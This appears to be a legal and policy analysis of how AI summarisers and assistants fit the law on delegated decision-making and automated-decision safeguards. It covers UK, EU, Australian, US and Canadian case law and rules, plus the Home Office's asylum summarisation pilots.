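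The minister reconsidered the decision and approved the road again. Campaigners challenged the new briefing too, but the Court of Appeal dismissed all five of their main arguments in *Save Stonehenge v Secretary of State for Transport* (2024). The judgment, published by The National Archives, describes how officials had avoided one gap. When experts objected that the road would cut through a prehistoric settlement with burials, officials asked the road company whether and where it had assessed the site, and the minister addressed the answer in his decision letter. English law therefore gives officials wide latitude to summarise, provided that their summaries cover everything the decision-maker must assess.

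### When the decision-maker must read the evidence in person

Some legislation requires officials to do more than rely on an adequate brief. *Tickner v Chapman* (1995) concerned a proposed bridge to Hindmarsh Island in South Australia. Aboriginal women objected that the bridge would damage a place of spiritual importance, and put some of their reasons in envelopes that only women were to read. The statute required Robert Tickner, the federal minister, to consider the representations before he could ban the bridge. He respected the women's condition by leaving the envelopes to a female member of his staff, and then banned the bridge for 25 years.

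The Full Federal Court upheld a ruling that the ban was invalid. Parliament had given the minister a personal duty to consider the representations, which required an "active intellectual process" directed at their contents. Staff could help, for instance by sorting submissions or condensing repetitive ones, but they could not consider the representations for him. Tickner had an honourable motive, protecting the women's confidence, but the women lost the ban as a result.

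The Australian High Court returned to the question in *Plaintiff M1/2021 v Minister for Home Affairs* (2022), where a refugee who had lost his visa after a criminal conviction had asked the government to restore it. The majority held that whoever decides such a request must read, identify, understand and evaluate the person's representations. How much effort this takes depends on how long, clear and relevant the representations are, and the decision-maker may still give them little weight.

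The court has since made clear that the word "read" does not always rule out relying on a summary. In *Minister for Immigration v McQueen* (2024), it held that a minister personally deciding a request of this kind could rely on a departmental account of the representations without reading the originals, if the account was accurate and full enough. The more the law lets a minister rely on a summary, the more the validity of the decision depends on the summary's quality. An official who has both the full file and an AI assistant's outline would struggle to argue that she had no time to look at the file, but a court would still start from the wording of the statute that governs her decision.

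American law has a blunter formula, "the one who decides must hear". Chief Justice Hughes wrote it in *Morgan v United States* (1936), a dispute over the fees that agents charged for selling livestock at the Kansas City stockyards. The Secretary of Agriculture had set maximum rates after hearings that produced about 10,000 pages of testimony. The agents alleged that he had neither heard nor read the evidence and had adopted his subordinates' conclusions. The Supreme Court held that, if this was true, the agents had not received the full hearing the statute required. Hughes used "hear" to mean "consider". An examiner could take the evidence and competent subordinates could sift and analyse it, so long as the Secretary then weighed it.

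### What a court can find out afterwards

The agents got to question the Secretary, and when the case returned to the Supreme Court in 1938, it was clear that he had read parts of the record from time to time to get a general sense of it, read the summaries of argument, and discussed the case with his staff. The court accepted this as enough consideration, but it struck down the order because the agents never had a fair chance to answer what the government was proposing.

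In a later decision in the same litigation, *United States v Morgan* (1941), the court held that nobody should have questioned the Secretary at all. Justice Frankfurter compared him to a judge, whom no one may cross-examine about how he reached a judgment. American courts now generally presume that officials did their job properly, and allow questions about an official's thinking only in unusual circumstances, such as strong evidence of bad faith. Claimants can therefore seldom question an official about whether she considered the evidence, even though they have a right to a decision-maker who does.

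English procedure has a similar effect, though it has no rule quite like that. Sales explains that in judicial review, courts ordinarily don't hear oral evidence or order parties to hand over documents. They rely instead on the authority's duty of candour, which requires it to explain all the relevant facts fully. He expects disputes about software to need more expert evidence and technical documents, and perhaps cross-examination of experts.

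In the kava case, *National Association of Health Stores v Department of Health*, the health shops accepted the department's account of what officials had told ministers. According to the case note, the court would otherwise have insisted on seeing the briefing itself, because an honest witness and a court often read the same document differently. By the same reasoning, a court reviewing an AI-assisted decision should see the summary that was on the official's screen, which is possible only if the department kept a copy.

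Written reasons are the other main evidence. English courts dislike reasons that an authority first gives after a challenge begins, because even an honest official may reshape her memory to meet the complaint. Sales thinks courts could be somewhat more flexible about later explanations of automated decisions, because software may not be able to give reasons at the time. He thinks they should still scrutinise those explanations, especially where the responsible official cannot explain the system's result herself. Even reasons written at the time of the decision may not record anyone's thinking if an AI assistant drafted them.

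### The duty to inquire, and whether it covers the software

Decision-makers must also take reasonable steps to find out what they need to know. The duty takes its name from Tameside, a local council in the north of England. The council had planned to replace its grammar schools, which select pupils by ability, with schools open to all. A newly elected council decided to keep the grammar schools, which left little time to choose pupils before term started, and teachers threatened not to cooperate. The Education Secretary could intervene if the council was acting unreasonably, and he ordered it to carry out the original plan.

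The House of Lords, then the highest court, ruled against the minister in a judgment reported in 1977. Lord Diplock asked two questions, which Samiul Huq (2026) explains in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, a post for the UK Constitutional Law Association. The first was whether the minister had asked himself the right question, which was whether the difficulties made it unreasonable for the council to go ahead. The second was whether he had taken reasonable steps to get the information he needed to answer it. The minister knew about the teachers' threat, but he had not established whether the council could run a reasonably satisfactory selection without the teachers.

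Later courts have kept the duty limited. In a 2014 case brought by the Plantagenet Alliance over the reburial of King Richard III, the High Court held that the authority decides how far to inquire. A judge intervenes only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had enough information, which is known as the *Wednesbury* standard after a 1947 case. It is not enough for a claimant to show that further inquiries would have been sensible. In *Balajigari v Home Secretary* (2019), the court took a slightly stricter approach, saying that the wider an authority's discretion, the more important it is to have the relevant information. Kumar-Banerjee (2026), in *The Tameside Duty Under the Adults At Risk Policy*, reports that a recent case suggests a more demanding duty in some decisions to detain migrants.

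Huq argues that when AI materially influences a decision, the authority must inquire into the software as well as the individual's circumstances. It should find out whether the system suits the task and how reliable the system is. The more the authority relies on the output, the more closely it should inquire. He wants the common law to impose this duty because the statutory safeguards for solely automated decisions do not apply where a human is meaningfully involved.

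Huq and Paul Craig, who wrote a leading textbook on administrative law, disagree about how closely judges should review these decisions. Craig questions whether the *Wednesbury* standard is sufficient when AI contributes significantly to a decision, and suggests more searching review where fundamental rights or other important interests are at risk. Huq thinks the existing standard is adequate. If an official relies heavily on a recommendation, information about the system's reliability becomes central to a rational decision, so a court can require more inquiry without changing its test.

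Huq's approach is easier for a judge to adopt because it needs no new doctrine. It also lets the public authority decide, in the first instance, how much testing is enough. A department that ignored accuracy altogether would be vulnerable to legal challenge, but one that ran a small, unimpressive trial might survive it. Craig's worry is therefore fair in a case about asylum or liberty.

One appeal ruling supports the idea that authorities must examine the systems they buy. In *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), a man challenged the force's use of live facial recognition. The Court of Appeal held that the police had breached their statutory duty to consider equality because they had never satisfied themselves that the software was free of unacceptable racial or sex bias. The supplier's commercial secrecy was understandable but did not excuse them. The court based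 its ruling on the equality duty, not *Tameside*, so the case supports Huq's argument only by analogy, though the analogy is close. The law firm Browne Jacobson's *AI in local decision making* likewise warns councils that they may struggle to defend a decision if they cannot explain the provenance, relevance or quality of key inputs.

The barristers for the Open Rights Group go further than Huq on asylum, where they think the Home Office is under a "heightened" duty to inquire because a wrong refusal can send someone back to torture. Before adopting the tools, in their view, the department had to:

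- measure how often the outputs are inaccurate
- assess whether the tools make asylum decisions worse
- test for bias and discrimination
- consider whether something other than these tools could save as much time

They would also require it to keep monitoring all of this after launch, and on the public evidence they thought its inquiries inadequate.

Their other main criticism is that officials may fail to consider relevant evidence. They see no problem if an official uses the summary as an aid and properly considers the whole transcript. But if she relies on the summary instead, and it leaves out something relevant, she has probably broken the duty to consider everything material. They call this a "significant risk" because they could find no adequate safeguard against it. A decision could also fail if the official based it on a mistake in the summary. Alex Norris's later statement that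 officials must read all the evidence answers part of this criticism.

The government's AI Playbook may help a claimant, though probably not as a binding rule. Public bodies must normally follow their published policies unless they have good reason not to. The barristers doubt that this principle makes the whole Playbook enforceable, because much of it does not address particular decisions. They think a specific Home Office policy on AI in asylum cases would be enforceable, so the department has reason to be careful about what it promises.

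### The walking case under these rules

Suppose the official in the walking case reads the summary, "can walk 50 metres", then finds the words about pain in the file, decides the pain is slight, and awards 8 points. She has acted lawfully as far as these rules go. Carltona lets her decide for the minister, the law lets her use an aid, and the weight she gives the pain is largely up to her. A tribunal may disagree with her conclusion, but she has not left any part of the decision to the assistant.

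If the official reads only the summary, her decision is open to legal challenge. She had to consider the claimant's pain, as the minister had to consider the company's corrected account in *Peko-Wallsend*, because the missing words affect how well and how often the claimant can walk, which the Regulations require the official to assess. The DWP could not defend the decision by saying that the full sentence was in its computer system, just as the health department could not rely on what its civil servants knew. It would have a stronger defence if the summary had left out something peripheral, such as the name of the park where the claimant walks.

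Suppose the assistant also suggests 8 points, and the office routinely accepts its scores unless a team leader objects. Even a perfect summary would not make that practice lawful, because the official has stopped deciding, as the housing minister did in *Lavender*. If the department's tests had shown that the assistant tends to omit remarks about pain, but nobody warned the officials who use it, the claimant could add a complaint under *Tameside*. Test results in another team's files would not help much if the official had never heard of them.

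She might still find this hard to prove. If the decision letter gives the distance and never mentions pain, she can point to the omission. But if the assistant drafts a sentence saying that the official "considered all the evidence, including your pain", the letter looks sound whatever the official read. The Stonehenge decision letter contained a similar assurance, which the campaigners rebutted because the court could establish what the minister had been given.

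A PIP claimant would usually ask for reconsideration and then appeal to a tribunal, rather than start with judicial review. The tribunal can look at the evidence afresh, so she could win more points without showing that the official broke any rule of public law. These rules matter most to people with no full appeal and to anyone challenging the system itself, not just one result.

### When the decision-maker is a judge

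A judge has no equivalent of the Carltona principle. The parties are entitled to that judge's own decision and, usually, to reasons that show how the judge reached it. Judges may still use assistants for some of the preparation.

In *VP Evans v HMRC* (2025), a dispute with the UK tax authority, Judge Christopher McNall disclosed that he had used AI to help produce his ruling. The case raised the narrow issue of whether one side had to hand over certain documents. He decided it without a hearing and did not have to judge whether anyone was telling the truth. He summarised the documents using a version of Microsoft's Copilot that the judiciary provides on its own secure system, treated the summaries as a first draft, and satisfied himself that they were accurate. He did not use it for legal research. He stressed that he was the decision-maker and responsible for the text.

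McNall chose a case that was easy for the technology and explained why. His ruling does not bind other judges, and the parties had not argued about whether he could work this way. But his conditions fit the older cases well, since he checked the summaries against the originals and did the evaluation himself. A disputed asylum claim would not meet his description of a suitable case, because it often depends on whether the official believes the claimant.

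The official October 2025 guidance for judges in England and Wales requires less disclosure than McNall's example might suggest. Judges are personally responsible for whatever appears in their name, must protect confidential information, and must check AI output for accuracy. Judges who follow the guidance generally need not tell the parties what preparatory work went into a judgment. Judicial assistants' work has traditionally been treated the same way, and the parties never see their notes. Without disclosure, a litigant may not know there was a summary to question.

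In judgment T-323 of 2024, Colombia's Constitutional Court reviewed an appeal judge's use of ChatGPT. The judge had ruled that an insurer should cover an autistic child's treatment and travel without extra charges, and had included ChatGPT's answers in the ruling. The court found no breach of the right to a fair process, because the judge had reached and reasoned the decision before consulting the chatbot. It still called for transparency about such use, insisted that AI cannot replace a judge's reasoning, and ordered the judiciary's governing body to produce guidelines.

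A judge in the Argentine province of Chubut sentenced a man to two and a half years in prison for robbery, in a written judgment that still contained a chatbot's note that the rewritten section was ready to copy and paste. In October 2025 the criminal appeal court in Esquel annulled the conviction, although the defence had not raised the point. The judge had not disclosed what he asked the software or how much of the text it wrote, so the appeal judges could not trace his reasoning or tell whether he had delegated part of the decision. They did not need to find that the verdict was wrong to annul the conviction, and they ordered a new trial before a different judge.

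## When statutes treat AI assistance as the decision

Judges developed the rules on delegation and relevant evidence case by case, and they apply them only after somebody complains. Legislators have tried to define in advance when software is helping an official and when it is making the decision. Several laws now give people extra protection when software makes a decision about them. How far that protection extends depends largely on how involved an official must be before it no longer applies.

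Laws and government policies use different tests. Under EU data protection law, the test is how heavily the outcome depended on the software. Under British law, it is what the official did, and under the EU's AI Act, it is mainly what the system is for. Canadian government policy covers software even if it only assists with a decision, while the American equivalent covers software whose output is a main reason for the decision. A software-generated summary may therefore count as automation in Canada but as part of an ordinary human decision in Britain.

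### The EU's restriction on solely automated decisions

The European rule began with a French law of 1978, which barred courts from basing a decision that assessed someone's behaviour solely on automated processing (Rijo 2026, *Explaining automated decision-making*). An EU directive extended the idea in 1995, and the rule is now Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have a legal effect on a person or affect her to a similar degree. Refusing a social benefit counts as a legal effect.

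The article allows such decisions where a contract makes them necessary, the person explicitly consents, or EU or national law authorises them. A government will usually need authorisation by law. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnicity.

An authority cannot stop its decisions from counting as "solely" automated just by having an official click "approve" on every case. European data protection regulators said in guidelines they adopted in 2017 that human involvement must be more than a token review.

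A harder problem arises when a human makes the final choice but nearly always follows the software. The EU's Court of Justice dealt with this in its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023. SCHUFA is a German credit bureau that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. It gave her the score and an outline of the method, but withheld the details as a trade secret. It also said that it only supplied information, and its customers, such as banks, made the decisions. According to the German court that referred the case, a bank would refuse a loan in almost every case where the score was too low.

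The Court of Justice held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The court was worried about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score because it had decided nothing, and the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated.

An assistant that proposes 8 points for a benefit claimant is in much the same position as the credit bureau if officials almost always adopt its proposals. The analogy is weaker for a department's own assistant, because the department controls both the software and the decision and cannot send the claimant elsewhere for an explanation. *SCHUFA* applies much less readily to summaries than to suggestions, because a credit score evaluates a person, while a summary may contain no conclusion about her. A court could say that officials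 draw strongly on a summary if they read little else, but it would have to stretch the word "decision" to cover a description of a file.

Article 22 has not changed since that judgment, although the European Commission proposed amending it in November 2025 in its Digital Omnibus package. The campaign network EDRi (2026) objected that the proposal would make the article weaker than a prohibition with limited exceptions. Member states then seem to have resisted. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that an early compromise text had dropped the changes to the article's structure, though the final text may differ.

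The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that negotiations on the final text cannot start until the European Parliament also has a position. *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) gives February 2027 as the likely date for that. Until then, the existing rules apply in full.

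### Britain's test of meaningful human involvement

The UK kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced its Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which have been fully in force since 5 February 2026. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision relied on profiling, which means using software to evaluate a person from their data.

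The new articles permit most solely automated decisions if the organisation provides the safeguards in Article 22C, such as a chance to contest the result. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), describes this as a move from a prohibition to "a right of challenge with safeguards", according to the law firm Covington's blog Inside Privacy.

Article 22B still prohibits software alone from making decisions that use sensitive data, unless the person explicitly consents or, broadly, the law authorises the decision and there is a substantial public interest in it. (A separate condition covers contracts.) Officials use assistants in many decisions that involve such data. A PIP claim is about health, and an asylum claim often concerns the claimant's religion, politics or sexuality. If an official's involvement in one of these cases turns out to have been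 a formality, the decision itself may be unlawful, even if no safeguards were missing.

The DWP might answer by pointing to the 1998 Act that lets computers make certain social security decisions. The Home Office would need to find similar authority for asylum decisions, so it matters a good deal that its officials make those decisions themselves, as Alex Norris told Parliament they do.

The Act does not define "meaningful". The most detailed interpretation is in the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance dated 31 March 2026 (ADM stands for automated decision-making). It has five criteria, which it says are not exhaustive. The person involved should:

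- review the decision at a point when the review can affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change the decision
- have enough training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks
- take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision

The official should meet these criteria in every case, because decisions that nobody checks have no human involvement. A team leader who spot-checks one decision in fifty may learn a lot about the system's quality, but she has taken no part in the other forty-nine.

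The review must also come before the decision takes effect, while the official can still change the result. Designing the system or just entering the data does not count as involvement. The ICO says that organisations "must" get the timing right and "should" keep a record of how the human took part. A department without this record would struggle to prove that its official had done more than sign.

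The guidance may still change. The ICO's (2026) consultation on it closed on 29 May, and the text was still a draft in June. According to the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), the previous version will remain available until the new one is final, and the guidance will later contribute to a statutory code of practice.

The draft's examples all involve data such as scores, pay rates and attendance records, and none involves a summary. This leaves the fifth criterion unclear for the official in the walking case, who has read only "can walk 50 metres". She makes her decision before the letter goes out, is free to award 12 points, and has been on the training course. She fails the test if the "relevant data" is the claimant's file, because she never considered the page about pain, but passes if it is only the material she worked from. The first reading is better, because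 on the second an assistant could reduce what an official has to consider by leaving things out. The ICO could settle the point with one more example.

Parliament wrote a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions are entirely automated only if nobody has "an opportunity" to accept, reject or influence the result, so an opportunity that nobody takes is enough to keep a decision out of that category. For ordinary departments, "meaningful" must mean more than an unused opportunity.

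### Calling a system "decision support"

Organisations usually decide for themselves whether their software supports decisions or makes them, and some get it wrong. Between March 2025 and January 2026, the ICO gathered evidence from more than 30 employers about their recruitment software. Inside Privacy reports that many described their tools as decision support, although the ICO's evidence suggested that often no human was meaningfully involved. The findings cannot show how often government departments make the same mistake, because these employers volunteered and were hiring staff, though firms that volunteer to talk to their regulator are unlikely to be the most careless.

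Official statistics probably have the same weakness. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft assessment of the guidance's likely effects, reports that only 1% of UK businesses handling digital personal data said they used automated decision-making in 2024. It attributes the low figure partly to many organisations classifying their systems as "decision support", and infers that those systems keep some human involvement. That inference seems generous given the recruitment findings. Financial firms use the term "automated decision-making" more loosely. They reported that 55% of their AI applications involved it, but that only 2% of those automated uses were fully autonomous.

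Surveys of human checking are no more reliable on this point. In one survey that the ICO cites, 84% of organisations using AI said they check automated outputs, and 67% reported significant checking. These figures are self-reported and do not show whether anyone compared an output with the source record.

One British rule does cover assistance. It requires central government departments to publish details of algorithmic tools that have a "significant influence" on decisions affecting the public. A department may therefore have to disclose an assistant even if it calls it an aid to human decision-makers, provided it accepts that the aid has significant influence. By November 2025 the register of these tools listed more than 100 systems.

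### The AI Act's list of high-risk uses

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI systems by their purpose. Its heaviest general duties, which include managing risks, keeping logs and providing for human oversight, apply to "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including evaluating whether people are eligible for essential public benefits, helping judges to research and interpret facts and law, and assisting authorities in examining applications for asylum, visas or residence permits.

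The asylum and court entries both use the word "assist", so a system can be high-risk even though a human makes the decision. Article 6(3) then exempts some systems on the list if they pose no significant risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights. A system can qualify in four ways:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents into categories.
- It improves work that a human has already completed, for instance by polishing the language of a letter.
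- It detects departures from earlier patterns of decisions, and does not replace or influence the completed human assessment without proper human review.
- It performs a task that is preparatory to an assessment.

A system that profiles people can never use the exemption.

The duties for high-risk systems were due to begin in August 2026, but the AI part of the Digital Omnibus, which became law in July, postponed them. According to *The Digital Omnibus*, an analysis by the law firm NautaDutilh, systems for the uses in Annex III, which include asylum and benefits, must now comply from 2 December 2027, and systems built into regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028. The amendments kept the Act's method of classifying systems by risk.

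### Is an asylum interview summariser high-risk?

The AI Act does not bind the Home Office, but suppose an EU country's asylum agency introduced a tool like Asylum Case Summarisation. The tool would be on the list because it would assist an authority in examining asylum applications. The agency would need an exemption, and the obvious one is for preparatory tasks.

The agency has a respectable case. The Act requires a system to meet only one of the four conditions, and this one depends on what the system is intended to do. The agency intends the summary to prepare the official for her own assessment. The Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the start, give file-handling software as an example of a preparatory tool. They include indexing, searching and text processing among its functions, and a summariser processes text.

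But the Act describes a system without significant risk as one "not materially influencing the outcome of decision making", which the recitals explain as having no impact on the substance of the decision. A summary that drops the detail that made a claimant's story believable affects the substance, even if the developer only meant to save the official time. The asylum entry in the list also covers "related assessments of the reliability of evidence", and Johari thinks a tidied-up summary can mislead in those assessments.

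An index or search tool should qualify for the exemption, as should a tool that copies a claimant's name and date of birth into a form. A tool that rewrites a claimant's testimony probably should not. Lin and colleagues found omissions in medical summaries, so an agency would need good evidence that its own tool does much better before claiming that the summaries had no material influence on the decision. Requiring officials to read the whole transcript would help the agency's case, but only if they actually read it.

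The exemption would clearly not apply if the tool scored the claimant's credibility or predicted from her answers how truthful she was likely to be. It would then be evaluating her as a person, which is profiling.

The system's provider, which could be the agency itself if it built the tool, makes the first assessment and has to document it. This gives an agency that wants to avoid the duties some room to describe its summariser as preparatory, though a regulator can later disagree.

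If the summariser is high-risk, Article 14 requires it to be designed so that people can oversee it effectively while using it. The official must be able to understand the system's limitations, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override that output. Article 14 also mentions automation bias, particularly in systems that give information or recommendations to human decision-makers. An official's involvement therefore does not take a system outside the AI Act, although it can have that effect under data protection law.

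Officials may still fail to oversee a system that allows oversight. The Act separately requires organisations using high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Omnibus amendments have weakened a more general duty to ensure that staff understand AI. According to NautaDutilh, organisations must now help their staff develop knowledge of AI, but need not guarantee a particular level.

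### Rules that cover assistance from the start

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making avoids much of this argument with a broad definition. It applies to technology that "assists or replaces the judgment of human decision-makers" when a federal department uses it for an administrative decision or a related assessment of a client. The government's guide to generative AI lists summarising a client's data as an example of a covered use because the summary can affect how an officer sees the case, which is very close to the filter view.

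Before using such a system, a department must complete and publish an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that places the system at one of four impact levels. At the two highest levels, a human must make the final decision. For more serious decisions, Canada therefore requires human involvement in addition to the department's other duties, whereas in Britain human involvement can remove the duties in Articles 22B and 22C.

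A definition this broad needs limits. A spelling checker assists an officer but does not assess the client, so the directive should not apply to it. A search tool that ranks the pages of a client's file is a borderline case, since the officer may never read the lowest-ranked pages. The directive is also internal government policy, which is usually harder for a claimant to enforce than a statute.

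The US government's test is narrower. Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025, requires federal agencies to take extra precautions with "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact when its output "serves as a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety, whether or not a human oversees the decision. Agencies must test these systems before use, assess their impact, monitor their performance, train staff, and give people a way to appeal.

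The phrase "a principal basis" is easy to apply to a suggested score but hard to apply to a summary. The summary is one influence among many if an official reads the whole file, but if she reads only the summary, every fact she relies on comes from it and her decision seems to have no other basis. The same tool could be high-impact in one office and not in another. An agency that classifies the tool before anyone uses it has to guess how its staff will behave, and will probably assume that they follow instructions.

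Australia has a broader disclosure rule. *New resources on transparency for use of AI and automated decision-making* (2026), from the privacy regulator, the OAIC, explains that organisations covered by the country's privacy law will have to include information in their privacy policies if they use a computer program to "make or inform" decisions that significantly affect people. A summary plainly informs a decision. But a privacy policy tells the public only that a department uses such a program, and doesn't tell a claimant what the program wrote about her.

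### One assistant under five tests

The table applies the five main tests to a benefit or asylum claim in which an official signs the decision. Courts have not ruled on most of these uses of AI, so many entries are predictions.

| Test | Extraction | Summary | Suggestion | Draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU GDPR, Article 22: is the decision solely automated, including where someone "draws strongly" on a score? | Unlikely to apply, because copying facts evaluates nobody | Uncertain, because a summary may contain no conclusion | Applies if officials nearly always follow it | Unlikely to apply if the official has already decided |
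| UK GDPR, Article 22A: was there "meaningful human involvement"? | Safeguards fall away if the official assesses the facts herself | Safeguards fall away if she considers the evidence, and perhaps even if she reads only the summary | Safeguards fall away if she reviews each case and can change the result | Safeguards fall away if she worked out the result herself |
| EU AI Act, Article 6(3): is a listed use exempt? | Probably exempt as a narrow procedural task | Disputed, but probably high-risk for asylum testimony | High-risk | Exempt if it polishes her reasons, probably high-risk if it supplies them |
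| Canadian directive: does it assist judgement about a client? | Covered if it feeds an assessment of the client | Covered | Covered | Covered if it supplies reasoning, probably not if it only formats a letter |
| US M-25-21: is the output "a principal basis"? | Usually no, unless one extracted fact settles the case | Only if officials rely mainly on it | Yes, if officials usually follow it | No, if the official has already decided |

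The most serious gap is in the British row. Suppose the official in the walking case reads the summary, opens two other pages of the file, and awards 8 points. She has the authority and training to choose differently, and the department records that she took part. She clearly meets four of the ICO's criteria and arguably the fifth. If so, Articles 22B and 22C do not apply, and the claimant has no right under them to learn how the decision was made or contest it. The claimant would have had both rights if software had awarded the same 8 points with no official involved, even though the missing words about pain could have cost her the enhanced rate in either case.

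An authority can take its system outside the safeguards by adding a human reviewer, and the claimant then loses those safeguards even if the reviewer misses an error. Huq wants the common law to fill this gap. He uses the legal scholar Oliver Butler's term for such arrangements, "augmented decision-making systems".

There are good reasons to set a threshold somewhere. One of the main safeguards for automated decisions is the right to have a human look at the case, which seems unnecessary if a human already has. Almost every official decision now involves some software, and few people would want formal safeguards whenever an official uses a spreadsheet. The claimant also keeps some protection. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report for London councils written with the law firm Shoosmiths, points out that wider data protection law and other public-sector rules often still require human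 review and transparency. A PIP claimant can also ask for reconsideration and appeal, however the department reached its decision.

These points justify a threshold, but not the one Britain has set. An official who never saw the evidence about pain has not given the claimant the human consideration the safeguard is meant to secure. An appeal is a poor substitute if the claimant does not know that the official used a summary.

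Ministers could close much of this gap without a new Act. Article 22D lets them make regulations, with Parliament's approval, that specify when human involvement does or does not count as meaningful. They could specify that an official who has read only an AI-generated summary has not been meaningfully involved, although the same power would let them specify the opposite.

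## Whether a summary can leave the judgement with the official

An official who relies on a summary knows only what it includes. How much this limits her judgement depends on what summaries tend to leave out and whether she can find it in the source record. The Home Office's asylum tools are the best British test case, because ministers, inspectors and campaigners have made a good deal of information about them public.

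### Four kinds of error

In an invented asylum interview, the claimant says: "The police came to my uncle's house twice. I think they were looking for me. They have never arrested me." A summary of these three sentences can go wrong in four ways.

| Error | What the summary does | Example | Would a source link expose it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | States something the record does not contain | "Police arrested his uncle" | Usually, because the linked passage does not support it |
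| Lost qualification | Turns a hedged or partial statement into a flat one | "Police went to his uncle's house twice to look for him" | Yes, if the official reads the whole passage |
| Omission | Leaves out a fact that matters | "He has never been arrested" | No, because nothing points to the missing visits |
| Changed emphasis | Keeps the facts but alters how important they seem | "He has never been arrested, although police visited a relative" | Rarely, because each link leads to a passage that supports the statement |

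Links to sources don't reveal improper omissions or misplaced emphasis, the two errors closest to the official's own job of deciding what matters and how much. Everyone agrees that an invented fact is an error, but two competent readers can disagree about the other two. Every summary omits things and puts something first, and whether it did so wrongly depends on the legal test the official has to apply.

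Leaving out a qualification can also hurt the person, even if it makes his claim sound stronger. Suppose a summary says "Police went to his uncle's house twice to look for him", but the transcript shows that he only thinks so. An official who then reads the transcript may decide that he exaggerated, when in fact the software left out his qualification.

### The 2024 pilots

The Home Office tried Asylum Case Summarisation in two of its decision-making units in 2024. In May and June, 60 officials used the summaries and 15 worked without them. In September and October, 45 used them and 15 did not. The officials logged 334 cases with a summary and 95 without, about three per person in each eight-week phase.

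Officials with summaries finished each interview transcript 23 minutes faster on average, a saving of 32%. That works out to about 72 minutes without a summary and 49 with one. The times came from the officials' own logs.

Technical specialists checked each summary before any official saw it. They removed 9% of the summaries for being inaccurate or incomplete, and officials handled those cases in the usual way.

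A survey after the first phase drew 26 replies. 77% of respondents said the summary helped them understand the case quickly and 65% wanted to keep using the tool, but only 42% thought it gave the right amount of information. The department also reported that 23% of users were not fully confident in the summaries, which matches 6 people out of 26. The survey after the second phase drew only six replies, and the department left them out.

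Both sides have since used the 23% without saying how few people it probably represents. Norris gave it to Parliament in an answer about error rates, and the Open Rights Group called it a share of caseworkers in its briefing. Even if the 26 users were typical, the true share among all users could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 42%. The figure also measures how officials felt about the summaries, and some officials who felt confident may have been wrong.

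The summaries did not show where in the transcript each point came from, because the designers wanted to keep the pilot technically simple. An official who doubted a statement had to search the whole transcript for its source, and some officials said they saved little time as a result.

To see whether the tool affected decisions, reviewers checked a sample from each group using Calibre, the department's system for recording quality scores. They upheld a similar proportion of decisions in both groups and attributed none of the failures to the tool. The department concluded that the tool had neither improved nor harmed the quality of decisions.

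### Why the pilots could not settle the question

Officials in the pilot never saw the summaries the specialists judged worst. The comparison therefore shows what happens when an expert checks every summary first, which is not how the live system works. Yet Norris still cited the pilot as evidence of accuracy on 20 April 2026, a week before the tool went live.

The department chose the two units because they were available, and it warns that they may not represent the rest. It also does not report assigning officials to the two groups at random. If keener or quicker readers got the tool, some of the 23-minute difference would be due to them rather than to the tool. The figure also leaves out the time specialists spent checking the summaries.

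The numbers were too small to detect moderate harm. *An inspection of asylum casework* (Tuckett, 2026), a report by the government's independent borders inspector, says that reviewers rated 7% of sampled asylum decisions as unsatisfactory and probably wrong in the year to March 2025, which included the pilots. If the summaries had raised that rate to 10%, and reviewers had checked every case in the pilot, they would have expected about 33 wrong decisions among the 334 cases with summaries and about 7 among the 95 without. With groups this size, a difference between 10% and 7% often arises by chance. Reviewers checked only a sample of the cases, and the department did not publish its size.

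The quality scores are also unreliable. Tuckett's inspectors calculated that 54% of decisions were satisfactory in the year to October 2025, while the department's own analysis of the same period gave 62%, and nobody could reconcile the two. Senior caseworkers are supposed to check the technical specialists' assessments, but in some units they were not doing so. Where they did check, in the year that included the pilots, they rated only 28% of the specialists' work on decisions as satisfactory. Technical specialists had also decided which summaries were fit for the pilot, so the 9% may be too low.

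A comparison of outcomes can also miss errors that cancel out. If summaries made ten weak claims look strong and ten strong claims look weak, the proportion granted would not change, but twenty people would get the wrong decision. The department found no significant difference in outcomes for the most common nationality and acknowledged that it had too few cases to test other characteristics properly.

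The department interviewed 11 officials to find out whether they relied too heavily on the tool. None felt that a summary had influenced a decision or could do so. They were no doubt sincere, but an official who never learned that a summary had left out a fact would give the same answer.

A more direct test would be cheap and would put no claimant at risk. Two experienced caseworkers who had not seen the summaries could read a few hundred old transcripts and list the facts that matter to each claim. Researchers could then count how many of those facts each summary included, and how many it included with their caveats. Lin and colleagues did something similar with hospital records.

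### Live use since April 2026

The department kept checking summaries after the launch, but only a few. Between April and July 2026 its specialists assessed 203, of which 139 passed and 45 failed. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) takes these figures from freedom of information replies on the website WhatDoTheyKnow. Any summary that failed or that a specialist flagged went to a second review. Specialists had carried out 56 second reviews, in which 30 summaries failed.

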